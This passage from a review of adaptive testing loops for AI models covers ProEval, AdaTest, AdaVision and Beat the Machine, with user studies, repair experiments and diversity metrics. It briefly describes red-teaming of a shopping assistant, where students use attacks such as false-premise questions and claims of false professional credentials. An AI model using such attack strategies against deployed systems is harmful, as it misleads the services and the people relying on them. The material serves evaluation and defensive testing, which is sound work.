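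Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>ij</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>)(y<sub>ik</sub> − u<sub>k</sub>) / (N − 1),

where y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if model i failed on question j and 0 otherwise, u<sub>j</sub> is the average for question j, and N is the number of models. Suppose two of four models failed on both A and B, while the other two passed both. Each question starts at 0.5, and the covariance is 4 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.33, the same as each question's own variance. If the new model fails on A, the prediction for B rises from 0.5 to 1, ignoring noise. If the other two models had been the ones to fail on a third question, C, its prediction would fall to 0.

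New questions have no such record, so Huang and colleagues used embeddings to find failures. One version of the surrogate measures similarity with a standard embedding model. The other adds a small network, which they trained to make the surrogate fit the earlier models' results.

They then tried three ways to choose the next test:

- Pool selection uses the level-set rule to pick an existing question.
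- Guided generation gives the generator the highest-scoring pool questions as examples.
- Topic-guided generation also specifies a subject, which it chooses with UCB1, a bandit rule that adds a bonus for subjects with few tests.

In a run of 100 tests, the UCB1 bonus mostly spreads the tests across subjects. With 20 subjects, each would get five tests on average, for a bonus of √(2 ln 100 / 5) = 1.36. After eight tests, the bonus would be 1.07, which is only 0.29 lower, so a subject whose failure rate was 29 percentage points higher than the others' would get only about eight tests instead of five.

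### ProEval's failure rates

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target model and Gemini 3 Pro as the generator, with 100 tests per run. The questions came from or imitated two benchmarks. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. The table gives the results for the standard embeddings.

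| How the loop chose or wrote each test | StrategyQA: failure rate | StrategyQA: tests to first failure | GSM8K: failure rate | GSM8K: tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, at random | 17.3% | 9.3 | 7.0% | 11.7 |
| Pool, by the level-set rule | 48.0% | 3.0 | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| Generated without guidance | 30.3% | 3.7 | 7.3% | 27.0 |
| Generated on a random topic | 20.0% | 4.3 | 5.3% | 17.3 |
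| Generated from random examples | 22.3% | 4.3 | 6.3% | 27.3 |
| Generated from likely failures | 40.3% | 3.0 | 27.7% | 4.3 |
| Generated from likely failures, on a topic chosen by UCB1 | 26.0% | 4.3 | 31.3% | 3.3 |

Pool selection found 2.8 times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and 4.3 times as many on GSM8K. Guided generation was 1.3 times as productive as unguided generation on StrategyQA and 3.8 times as productive on GSM8K. The same generator wrote the guided and unguided tests, so a guided test should take only slightly more resources to produce, not counting those needed to collect the earlier models' results.

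Generation did not beat selection on StrategyQA, and the two were about equal on GSM8K. The advantage of generation is that it doesn't run out of questions. ProEval's version of GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and if the model fails 7% of them, as in the random sample, there are only about 92 failures to find. At 30 failures per 100 tests, selection would find them all after about 300 tests, and would slow down well before that.

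Huang and colleagues state that they averaged ten runs. However, all 40 failure rates and first-failure counts for the ten methods they compared end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages over three runs would. If they ran three, guided generation found about 121 failures on StrategyQA and unguided generation found about 91, in 300 tests each. The gap on GSM8K, about 83 failures against 22, is much less likely to be due to chance.

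### What the examples and topics contribute

On StrategyQA, the gain from guided generation depended on which examples the generator was shown. The failure rate was 40.3% with examples chosen as likely failures, 18 percentage points higher than the 22.3% with random examples. With no examples it was 30.3%, so showing random examples lowered the rate.

This comparison may overstate how much good examples help, because the prompt describes even the random examples as hard problems on which AI models had failed. Most of them were probably easy, so the generator was imitating easy questions that it had been told were hard. On GSM8K, the failure rate was 6.3% with random examples and 27.7% with likely failures, but the choice of examples may not explain the whole gap, because only the prompt with likely failures told the generator to mimic the examples' reasoning.

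Specifying a topic had mixed effects. On GSM8K, the topic-guided version had the highest failure rate of any generated tests, at 31.3%. On StrategyQA, its failure rate was 26.0%, lower than that of unguided generation. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that their methods consistently outperform unguided generation. With the trained embeddings, the topic-guided version did slightly better than unguided generation on StrategyQA, at 33.0%.

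Forcing a topic may make it harder to keep the pattern that caused the earlier failures. Random topics also lowered the failure rate for unguided generation on StrategyQA, from 30.3% to 20.0%. A tester may still accept fewer failures for more variety, because ten failures on different subjects could reveal more defects than fifteen on the same one.

### Earlier models or learning during the run

ProEval uses other models' results, which it has before the run, and the target model's results, which arrive one at a time. If most of the benefit comes from the other models' results, a tester could get much of it without a loop, by making a fixed suite of questions that those models got wrong.

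Huang and colleagues did not test separately how much the data from earlier models and the learning during a run each help ProEval find failures. None of their failure-finding experiments leaves out the data from other models or stops the learning once the run begins. Their appendix varies which earlier models supply the data, but it measures only how accurately ProEval estimates a model's overall performance. A badly chosen pair of source models could make the error of that estimate up to 100 times as large.

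Still, the timing of the failures suggests that the loop had useful information from the start and may not have learned much during the run. If pool selection had found failures at a steady rate of 30% on GSM8K, the first would have come after 3.3 tests on average, and it came after 4.0. On StrategyQA, the expected figure is 2.1 and the observed figure is 3.0. A loop that started with no information would begin at about the pace of random choice, which took 11.7 tests to find a failure on GSM8K and 9.3 on StrategyQA. Huang and colleagues also report that failures from guided generation accumulated at a nearly constant rate, whereas the rate should rise if the loop were learning a lot during the run.

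This suggests that ProEval had most of its advantage from the start. Some of that advantage may have come from the target model rather than from other models, because the method also begins with some of the target's results. The rate could also have stayed flat because learning offset a growing shortage of easily found failures.

The trained embeddings make the most direct use of other models' results, but they led to fewer failures than the standard embeddings in five of six comparisons. For guided generation on GSM8K, for example, the failure rate was 20.7% with trained embeddings and 27.7% with standard ones. Training the similarity measure on other models' results therefore brought no reliable gain. Those results could still be useful, because the standard version may also draw on them for its starting predictions.

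### Stronger target models and stronger generators

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more target models. The strongest, GPT-5, failed 15.4% of the guided tests and 5.1% of the unguided ones on StrategyQA-style questions, and 20.5% and 3.2% on mathematics problems. The weakest, Gemma 3 27B, failed far more often, with rates of 60.2% and 20.5% on StrategyQA-style questions and 70.3% and 15.4% on mathematics problems. The ratios of guided to unguided failure rates were similar for the two models. Guidance therefore seems to remain useful as models improve, even though each test becomes less likely to find a failure.

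They also kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target model and changed the generator. Guided generation again used the standard embeddings, with no set topic.

| Generator | StrategyQA, unguided | StrategyQA, guided | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.3% | 40.3% | 7.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 8.4% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 35.2% | 5.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.7% | 31.2% | 4.5% | 27.4% |
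| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 27.1% | 3.4% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 23.8% | 2.6% | 18.9% |

Stronger generators usually found more failures, although GPT-4o did better than the newer Gemini 3 Flash. On mathematics, guidance mattered more than the generator's strength. Gemma 3 27B, the weakest generator, found more than twice as many failures with guidance as GPT-5 did without it. A team that can't afford the best generator could still gain a lot by choosing good examples.

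The unguided rate of 30.3% for Gemini 3 Pro is twice the rate for any other generator in the table, and higher than the unguided rate for any other target model, including much weaker ones. If this rate is unusually high by chance, the main StrategyQA experiment understates the benefit of guidance. With GPT-5 as the generator, guidance multiplied the failure rate by 2.6 instead of 1.3.

Changing the generator can also change which failures a loop finds. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator but kept GPT-4o as the model being tested, the number of new tasks rose from 1,330 to 2,873. The extra tasks included more unusual combinations of subjects, such as biology with quantum physics. They suggest using several generators, since each tends to write its own style of test.

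Even a strong generator makes mistakes. In ProEval, Gemini 3 Pro's own answer was wrong on 8 of 80 sampled questions. One published example of a failure is an age puzzle that contradicts itself, because one condition makes a character 25 and a half years old and another makes him 13 and a third. Instructions to write harder questions may make such errors more common, in which case some of the apparent gain from guidance would come from faulty tests. But wrong answers probably don't explain why stronger generators found more failures, because weaker generators should make more of these mistakes.

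## Studies with people and reports from working teams

A person who reads each generated test before it counts can discard contradictory puzzles and tests with incorrect expected answers, which an automatic loop might record as model failures. Reading takes time, so studies of loops that include people usually compare failures found per minute rather than per test.

### How AdaTest works

AdaTest is the best-known loop of this kind. Ribeiro and Lundberg designed it so that a language model does the slow work of inventing tests and a person only has to recognise the good ones. One round has five steps:

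1. The user opens a topic, such as negated praise, that contains a few tests. Each test is an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment model should not call the sentence positive.
2. AdaTest copies seven of the tests into a prompt as a list. A language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) continues the list, typically 25 to 150 times.
3. The target model processes the new tests, and AdaTest sorts them by a failure score, such as the probability that the target model gives to the wrong label.
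4. The user reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and moves any that belong together into a subtopic.
5. The accepted tests join the topic and can appear in the next prompt.

AdaTest steers the search through its choice of the seven tests in the prompt. It ranks tests higher if they have high failure scores and lower if they closely resemble tests already chosen for the prompt. It also adds random noise and skips tests with a probability of 25%, so that the same strong failure doesn't rank first for every prompt. AdaTest puts the highest-ranked test last because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt.

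A test that passes can still guide the search if it comes close to failing. One user accepted these four suggestions in turn while looking for negative sentences that a commercial sentiment model would call positive:

| Test | Change from the previous test | Model's confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | none (first test) | 0 |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | names a food and moves the negation to the opinion | 0.28 |
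| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | swaps the food and drops "any" | 0.60 |
| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | swaps the food again and adds "very" | 0.94 |

Each sentence varies slightly from the one before, as happens when a language model imitates a list. If the target model had returned only its label, the first two sentences would both have counted as passes, and the loop could not have ranked the second as closer to a failure.

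### Ten experts with AdaTest and CheckList

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, covering each topic once with AdaTest and once with CheckList, in random order. The target models were Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used to suggest the next word in a text. Every task started with four tests that the model passed.

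Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. The advantage held on every topic. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

The published CheckList suite had already covered some of these topics. The same sentiment model had failed 4% of its tests in a set that included clearly positive sentences and 0% of those on negated positives, yet the participants found many failures on both topics. For example, the model correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. It also labelled "I will not be coming back" correctly, but changed the label to positive when the text continued with "I am sure I can find a better place". The 0% failure rate had shown only that the model could handle the wordings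 in the suite's templates.

Participants in the study's CheckList condition wrote new tests in an interface that showed the model's scores in real time, so they could see a failure and choose their next template accordingly. They were running a testing loop by hand, so the study did not compare a loop with a fixed suite. Failures per minute would not be a fair measure of a fixed suite, because a tester who runs an existing suite spends no time writing tests.

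Removing near-duplicates probably lowered CheckList's failure count more than AdaTest's, because a template produces many sentences that differ by a single word. This correction makes sense for a tester who cares about defects, but it means the fivefold advantage is not a ratio of raw failures.

The tests that a user accepts can later serve as a fixed suite for another model. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran a small set of tests collected on Microsoft's sentiment model against Google's, most topics revealed failures straight away. The immigration tests revealed none, but one round of new suggestions showed that Google's model classified "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. As with SEA's questions, the saved suite was a useful start but missed weaknesses specific to the new model.

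### Twenty-four non-experts

The second study compared AdaTest with manual testing. Its 24 participants, half progressive and half conservative, had no background in programming or data science. They tried to write political comments that they considered appropriate to post but that Perspective, a commercial content moderation model, would classify as toxic.

On each of two topics, participants tested a model by hand for five minutes and then used AdaTest for ten minutes. For the manual testing, they used an improved version of Dynabench, a platform on which people try to write inputs that a model gets wrong. The interface updated the model's prediction at every keystroke. Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

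Participants always did the manual test first, so some of the tenfold increase may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated a loose upper limit on this effect by comparing manual testing on the first and second topics. People did at most 2.5 times better on the second, which includes anything they had learned from ten minutes of seeing AdaTest's suggestions. Dividing ten by 2.5 still leaves a fourfold advantage, though this figure is rough because testing a second topic is different from testing the first one again.

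Participants also wrote tests on behalf of people with the opposite politics. Six other people judged whether the failures were comments they could see themselves posting. They approved tests twice as often when the writer held the political view that the test expressed. A tester can therefore produce many failures for an unfamiliar group, but a large share may be comments that the group wouldn't write.

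### Separating suggestions from selection

Unlike the comparison tools, AdaTest writes tests for its users and uses the target model's results to choose which tests they see and which ones shape the next round. Neither user study included a version with only one of these features, so it's unclear how much adaptive selection contributed to the fivefold and tenfold gains.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to write reading comprehension questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers. They randomly assigned the workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. In some versions, workers could accept, edit or ignore questions suggested by a language model, the generator. The researchers varied whether the system chose suggestions based on the probability the generator assigned them, the target model's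 uncertainty about its answer, or how little that answer overlapped with the expected one. Other workers then checked every question.

The table gives the results for workers who received no bonus for beating the target model.

| Suggestions | Questions that were valid failures | Time per question | Time per valid failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 57 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| Most likely first | 0.62% | 38 seconds | 2.4 hours |
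| Target model least sure first | 2.77% | 63 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Target model most wrong first | 4.02% | 56 seconds | 29 minutes |

Suggestions alone made the workers faster but no better at finding failures. When the suggestions were chosen by the target model's errors, workers needed about a fifth as much time per failure as they did with the most likely suggestions. The two lowest failure rates are each based on only about a dozen failures, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

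With a better generator, most of the gain came before the system used any result from the target model. Among workers who earned a bonus for beating the target model, those without suggestions needed 81 minutes per valid failure. Another group received suggested questions and answers from a generator trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. This group needed about 16 minutes with the most likely suggestions first, and ranking by the target model's errors reduced that only to 11. ProEval similarly seems to have gained most of its advantage before its run began.

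Across the six combinations of generator and task that Bartolo and colleagues tried, ranking suggestions by errors rather than likelihood cut the time per failure by a factor of 1.4 to 4.9. However, the generator never learned from the failures that workers found, so the experiment measures the value of running suggestions through the target model before a person reads them rather than the value of a full active learning loop.

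*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback, though it studies image models. In its user study, 40 people searched for failures in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, once with the full tool, AdaVision, and once with its adaptive features switched off. Both versions retrieved images from the same collection of five billion. The order of the rounds was random, and users tested a different category of image in each. They found close to twice as many failures with the adaptive version, and 12 of the 40 found at least two defects with it, compared with one person using the other version.

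Even this comparison changed several things at once. The non-adaptive version lacked retrieval based on past failures, but it also lacked automatic sorting of likely failures and suggestions for new topics. A smaller experiment varied only the retrieval. On 12 broad topics, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images each method returned. Once the adaptive method had found a few failures, it found more than the other method did. So feedback helps by itself, at least with images and a search engine that can measure how similar they are.

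### Students testing a shopping assistant

Suggestions from a newer language model can produce a large gain even when that model gets no feedback from the target model's failures. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students test a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half started with the AI help. One AI agent suggested attacks, such as a question that assumes something false about a product. Another judged whether the shopping assistant had failed, and a third drafted a report.

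The agent used the product, the type of customer and the kinds of failure the student had chosen to write its suggestions. Park and colleagues added follow-up suggestions, based on the assistant's latest answer, only after this study. The experiment therefore tests assistance with little or no adaptive selection.

With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, though half the students found no failures in either condition. In the same amount of time, students found 4.6 times as many failures with help (51 in 310 attacks) as without it (11 in 248). Experts had a similar advantage with AdaTest. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a modern generator with a list of attack strategies could produce a gain of that size without a loop.

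The students also tried more strategies when they had help, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5. The number of failure types they targeted barely changed. Assistance made rarely used strategies more common, but it added no new failure types or strategies, because the class of 71 had already covered them all without help. A team with only two or three testers might benefit more, since it could miss a strategy such as claiming false professional credentials, which only two students tried without help.

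### How testers use the suggestions

People differ widely in how much they rely on a generator. Of the 71 students, 21 ignored its suggestions, 33 used only its suggestions, and 17 combined them with their own ideas. Many who lacked an idea found the suggestions helpful, but some who already had one found that they narrowed their thinking. The students also often accepted the AI's verdict on a conversation with little change. In a loop where a person is supposed to be the oracle, this habit can unintentionally give that role to the judging model.

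AdaTest has a similar weakness, because users can't easily direct its search. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended it into AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). The new version lets users ask for tests in plain language, shows their topics as a tree, and adds a "Not Sure" verdict to pass and fail. The team first watched six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms use a prototype, then turned their strategies into reusable prompts.

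One of these strategies was to form a hypothesis about the defect behind a failure. A researcher saw the sentiment model classify "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misclassify any sentence that starts with good news and ends with bad. AdaTest++ includes a prompt for testing such guesses, in which the user specifies part of a sentence and the language model fills in the rest.

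Six software practitioners then used the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment model for bias and three tested a question-answering system built on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues compare this rate with those from earlier studies, which were 0.2 to 0.5 per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest, but those studies gave people narrower topics and different starting tests. There was no control group, so it is unclear from these rates whether the new features made testing faster or slower.

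The logs are more informative about how participants and the language model divided the work. The average participant wrote 5.6 of 27.6 failures by hand on the sentiment task and 7.3 of 19.6 on the question-answering task, and got the rest from the language model. Participants relied more on their own ideas at the start and more on the prompts later. One noticed that the sentiment model treated explanations of stigmatised situations as negative, then tried the same idea with criminal records and found eight more failures with a single prompt. An automatic search that relies on similar wording might not have connected the two topics.

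Participants looked mainly for evidence that their guesses were right. Two who suspected that the GPT-3 system couldn't do simple arithmetic ignored the questions it answered correctly and didn't save them. One who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for biased sentences, so the results could not show whether the word "Mormon" made any difference. A tester who discards the tests a model passes can collect many failures and still describe the defect incorrectly.

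### Paying people for confident errors

People can also search for failures without machine-written suggestions if they have a reason to look where the model is confident. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game in which crowd workers submitted web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. The classifiers identified pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers could avoid them.

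Random sampling works badly for this problem. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier is right 95% of the time. On average, it will miss one hate page in every 20,000 pages, and a tester who checks all 20,000 will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

The researchers changed the game several times before it worked. At first, workers had to wait for human judges and didn't know how well they were doing. When the researchers added instant predictions from the classifier, workers collected harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version gave each kind of error its own task and paid a larger bonus for errors the classifier made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents.

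Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with random samples of pages spread evenly across the range of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the pages submitted in the game were errors, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the shares were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier was fully confident that the page was harmless, whereas most errors in the random samples had scores near the decision threshold.

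These percentages overstate the game's efficiency. Workers could see the classifier's prediction before they submitted a page, so they could discard unsuccessful attempts, which aren't counted in the total. Finding a page on the web also takes longer than judging one from a list. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the type of errors found than about the number found per hour or dollar.

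The researchers also checked whether the errors had anything in common. They trained a new classifier on some of the errors from the game, and it did well on other errors from the game but poorly on those from the random samples. This suggests that the workers had found systematic blind spots rather than isolated errors, and that ordinary sampling had mostly missed them. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier could also have learned which kinds of page workers like to submit.

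### Repairing a model with the failures found

If a set of failures reveals a defect, training on them should also correct the model's errors on other inputs that the defect affects. Ribeiro and Lundberg tested this on a duplicate-question detector and a sentiment classifier. They used the published CheckList suites and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of the topic's tests wrong. The detector failed 22 of 53 topics and the classifier failed 11 of 39.

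For each model, they chose six topics it had failed and made training data for them in two ways. In the first, they took 50 examples per topic from CheckList. In the second, they started with five examples, ran AdaTest, retrained the model on the tests, and tested it again, repeating until new failures became hard to find. This took about three or four rounds and produced an average of 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment.

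Training on the AdaTest data nearly always fixed the targeted topics, along with some others, without breaking any. Training on the CheckList data often pushed topics the model had previously passed above the 20% failure threshold, even though CheckList had the advantage of training examples from the same suites used for evaluation.

Training on data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to cause failures in other topics. The sentiment model had labeled neutral statements about immigration negative, but after one round of training it labeled nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The next round of testing revealed this defect, and the training that followed fixed it. Similarly, after the duplicate-question model learned that "more patient" and "less irritable" can mean the same thing, it began to treat "more British" and "less American"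 as equivalent too.

This is the clearest evidence in the AdaTest experiments that repeating the rounds helps, because the first-round data also consisted of varied, machine-written tests. The smaller number of examples in the first round probably doesn't explain the difference, since using up to 500 CheckList examples per topic gave similar results to using 50. Unlike in an ordinary testing loop, the target model changed between rounds. The later tests therefore found what remained of the original defect as well as new shortcuts created by the repair, which no suite written in advance could have targeted.

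The repairs also carried over to data from other sources. The table shows accuracy after training on all six topics. PAWS contains pairs of questions that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent contains sentences that are difficult for sentiment models.

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
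| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

A team looking only at the ordinary test data would have had no reason to prefer either method. The methods differed only on the harder collections, where the AdaTest data helped and the CheckList data did considerable harm in one case.

### AdaTest in working teams

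Ribeiro and Lundberg also report four uses of AdaTest on commercial or company models. In two of them, a bilingual person with no technical background spent 20 minutes on each task, split between manual testing and AdaTest. On translation from English to Portuguese, the tester looked for wrong or inconsistent genders and found 32 failures with AdaTest, compared with 4 by hand. On a model that tags people's names, the tester found 16 failures with AdaTest, including a dog called Nathan tagged as a person, and none by hand. The manual translation tests combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, while the failures found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates. Both comparisons had only one participant.

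The other two cases have no control. A team responsible for a model that matches text with videos had already put it through several external reviews. One short session with AdaTest revealed a gender bias the team had not known about.

Another team was building a model to spot tasks, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow", in emails and meeting notes. The team had used CheckList to find defects and GPT-3 to write training data to fix them. Two members then used AdaTest for an hour and found defects in areas they had never tested, as well as defects they thought they had fixed. For example, the model still treated "John will wait for the decision" as a task.

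One member then spent about three hours repairing the model. The repaired model's F1 score, which combines the share of tasks it finds with the share of its detections that are right, was 0.77 on new data, compared with 0.66 for the version trained on the team's GPT-3 data. According to Microsoft, the earlier version had taken three months. But the team already knew their model well before the four hours with AdaTest, and the three months had included far more than looking for defects.

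A case report like this can show that a defect exists and that earlier testing missed it, which may be all a team needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. The report can't show that a loop finds defects faster than other methods, because another hour with a different tool, or a new colleague, might also have found something. Ribeiro and Lundberg are also reporting on their own tool, and a session that found nothing would have been less interesting to report.

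### Production assistants

In their work on Facebook's voice assistant, Sethi and colleagues selected 10,000 of about one million logged requests by uncertainty score and another 10,000 at random as a control. The requests selected by uncertainty included 5,620 failed tasks, about four times the 1,394 in the random sample.

However, nobody checked these failures by hand. An automatic measure counted a task as failed if the assistant ended with something like an error message instead of an answer. This measure can count a task as failed even if the language model interpreted the request correctly, or as successful if the model misinterpreted it and gave a confident but useless answer. It may also make uncertainty scores look more useful than they are. If the assistant tends to send an error message when it has low confidence in its interpretation of a request, low confidence will predict failed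 tasks partly because of how the measure defines failure.

In a separate test on 20,000 labelled requests, only 27% of the model's errors had an uncertainty score above 0.5, so the method could miss many of them. Sethi and colleagues found the ranking useful because they labelled only the top 1% of the pool, where errors were common. A team that wanted to find most of its model's errors would soon run out of uncertain requests to label.

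They then used the errors to repair the model. The system turned each misread request into templates and filled them with other names or titles, so "Please call mom" could produce "Please call dad". This raised accuracy from 5.5% to 70.6% on about 1,200 known errors, and from 93.9% to 95.0% on a random sample of production requests. Adding plain copies of the misread requests did better on both measures, at 95.8% and 95.4%, but the first result was mostly due to the model memorising the corrections. The linguists who used the system still wanted a person to review the generated data because some of it was nonsensical or wrongly labelled.

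The evidence from other assistants is weaker. Pascual and colleagues only simulated production, by hiding existing labels. Besides the result on their company's data, they report that matching training on the full data took 26% of the labels on a public set of flight queries and 55% on a public set of requests to virtual assistants. They present the misread calendar requests as defects worth fixing early, but don't report how many such patterns a random sample would have revealed.

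### What teams do now

Many teams already run an informal version of the loop. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* includes interviews with five practitioners who build applications such as banking chatbots and call summaries. They collected unexpected failures from colleagues and early users, added a rule to the prompt, and checked quickly whether it worked. Their test sets were often informal lists they had put together for the particular application. One practitioner spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the accuracy reached.

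In this routine, the team bases its next changes on failures, but users largely determine which inputs it sees. The tool described in the same paper writes new test cases around each failure and keeps them for later checks. In a controlled study, 16 people built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions with this tool than with the comparison tool. These results are useful to developers, but they don't measure how many failures people found per minute.

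Deciding what counts as a failure can take as much work as finding one. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, notes that they must assess qualities specific to their setting and often hard to define. Proposing tests faster doesn't remove this work and may add to it.

Park and colleagues also showed their students' results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested without finding a failure, and whether a successful attack would still work after a repair. They also treated the AI agents that helped the students as systems that someone would have to test and maintain.

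## Checking the count: invalid tests, duplicates and distinct defects

Suppose two testers each spend a day on the parcel company's classifier. One reports thirty failures, all cases of misread negated praise. The other reports twelve, two from each of six defects, including negated praise, sarcasm and typos. The first tester found 2.5 times as many failures, but the second found six defects for the company to repair instead of one.

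Most experiments report failures anyway, because counting defects requires someone to decide which failures come from the same defect. *CAFD* (2026), which proposes a testing method for neural networks, calls comparisons by failure rate "highly misleading" for this reason.

### Grouping the failures

The simplest correction is to remove near-duplicates. The tester keeps a failure only if its similarity to every failure already kept is below some threshold. This removes "I wouldn't call the courier helpful" if the tester has already kept the same sentence about the driver. It keeps "The packaging wasn't great", which fails for the same reason but shares almost no words with the others. The remaining count is therefore usually still higher than the number of defects.

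Clustering goes further by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. The count then depends on the grouping rule. Nguyen and Nguyen count a pattern only when it has at least M linked failures, and they let the user choose how strict the links must be. Suppose failure A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A does not resemble C. If M is 3, the three failures form one pattern when a chain of links is enough, but none when every pair must be linked. Raising M can reduce the number of patterns but never increase it. A tester can therefore change the count without running another test. Nguyen and Nguyen accept that what counts as a failure mode is partly subjective. For example, two doctors might give different but equally reasonable accounts of the same misclassified brain scans.

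### Diversity scores

Other studies skip the grouping and measure how varied the tests are. In ProEval, Huang and colleagues use two measures. The first is topic entropy,

H = −Σ<sub>t</sub> p(t) log<sub>2</sub> p(t) / log<sub>2</sub> |T|,

where p(t) is the share of the sample on topic t and |T| is the number of topics. It is 0 if everything is on one topic and 1 if the topics have equal shares.

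Topic entropy can rank the two testers in the wrong order. The thirty failures on negated praise score 1 if they are spread equally across six topics, such as drivers and refunds, while the twelve failures with six causes score 0 if they are all about drivers.

The second measure is embedding diversity,

D = (1/n) log det(K + εI),

where K contains the similarities between the embeddings of n texts, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the determinant above zero when two texts are identical. For two texts with similarity s, the determinant is about 1 − s², so it is 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9 and 1 if they are unrelated. Huang and colleagues rescale D to run from 0 to 1 and combine the two measures as

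overall diversity = 0.5 H + 0.5 min(D/2, 1).

They suggest that an overall score of 0.90 or more indicates highly distinct weaknesses. But their published scores follow the formula, which limits the overall score to 0.75 if D can't exceed 1. They also describe a score of about 0.5 as typical of minor variations on one failure pattern. That is probably too harsh, because random draws from an ordinary benchmark scored only 0.59.

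The table gives the scores for the versions with standard embeddings.

| How the loop chose or wrote each test | StrategyQA: topic entropy | StrategyQA: embedding diversity | GSM8K: topic entropy | GSM8K: embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, at random | 68.4% | 1.00 | 67.1% | 1.00 |
| Pool, by the level-set rule | 71.9% | 0.71 | 75.8% | 0.70 |
| Generated without guidance | 99.3% | 0.57 | 99.6% | 0.78 |
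| Generated from likely failures | 95.2% | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.99 |
| Generated from likely failures, on a topic chosen by UCB1 | 99.0% | 1.00 | 98.8% | 0.95 |

Selecting likely failures from the pool lowered embedding diversity by about 0.3 compared with random selection. It did not narrow the range of topics, and topic entropy rose slightly.

Generating new tests from likely failures restored nearly all of the lost diversity, even without specified topics. Adding topics raised topic entropy by only three or four percentage points, while embedding diversity rose on one benchmark and fell on the other. On StrategyQA, the failure rate also fell from 40.3% to 26.0% when topics were added, which is hard to justify unless the extra topics exposed new defects.

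We can't settle that from the scores, partly because they don't seem to describe only the failures. Huang and colleagues fix the sample at 100 texts, but random choice on GSM8K found about seven failures per run. Even ten runs would give only about 70 failures, so at least the sample for random choice on GSM8K must include questions the model answered correctly.

The link between diversity and defects is also weak in experiments that measured it directly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes drawing 60 random test sets at each of several sizes and counting how many error clusters were represented in each set. Across four image classifiers, the rank correlation between the number of clusters and a determinant-based diversity score was between 0.25 and 0.39. More varied sets tended to reveal more kinds of error, but a tester who used this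 score to choose between two sets could easily pick the worse one.

### Whether a cluster is a defect

The same researchers clustered the misclassified images by first running each one through a separate network to get 512 features, then adding the correct label and the model's incorrect label. They compressed these features into fewer dimensions and ran an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as noise.

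Each of six combinations of model and dataset produced between 2,880 and 11,296 errors, which clustering reduced to between 85 and 187 clusters. The model with the fewest errors had the most clusters, while one classifier of handwritten digits made more than three times as many errors but had fewer than half as many clusters. The two counts can therefore be far apart, though these results don't rank the models because the datasets differ. The method also discards isolated errors, so it would not count a defect that caused only one failure in the data.

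To check that each cluster had a single cause, the researchers retrained two of the models on the original data plus 85% of one cluster, then tested them on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each model. The original models had misclassified all of the images in these tests. The retrained models got 67% and 69% of the held-out images right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

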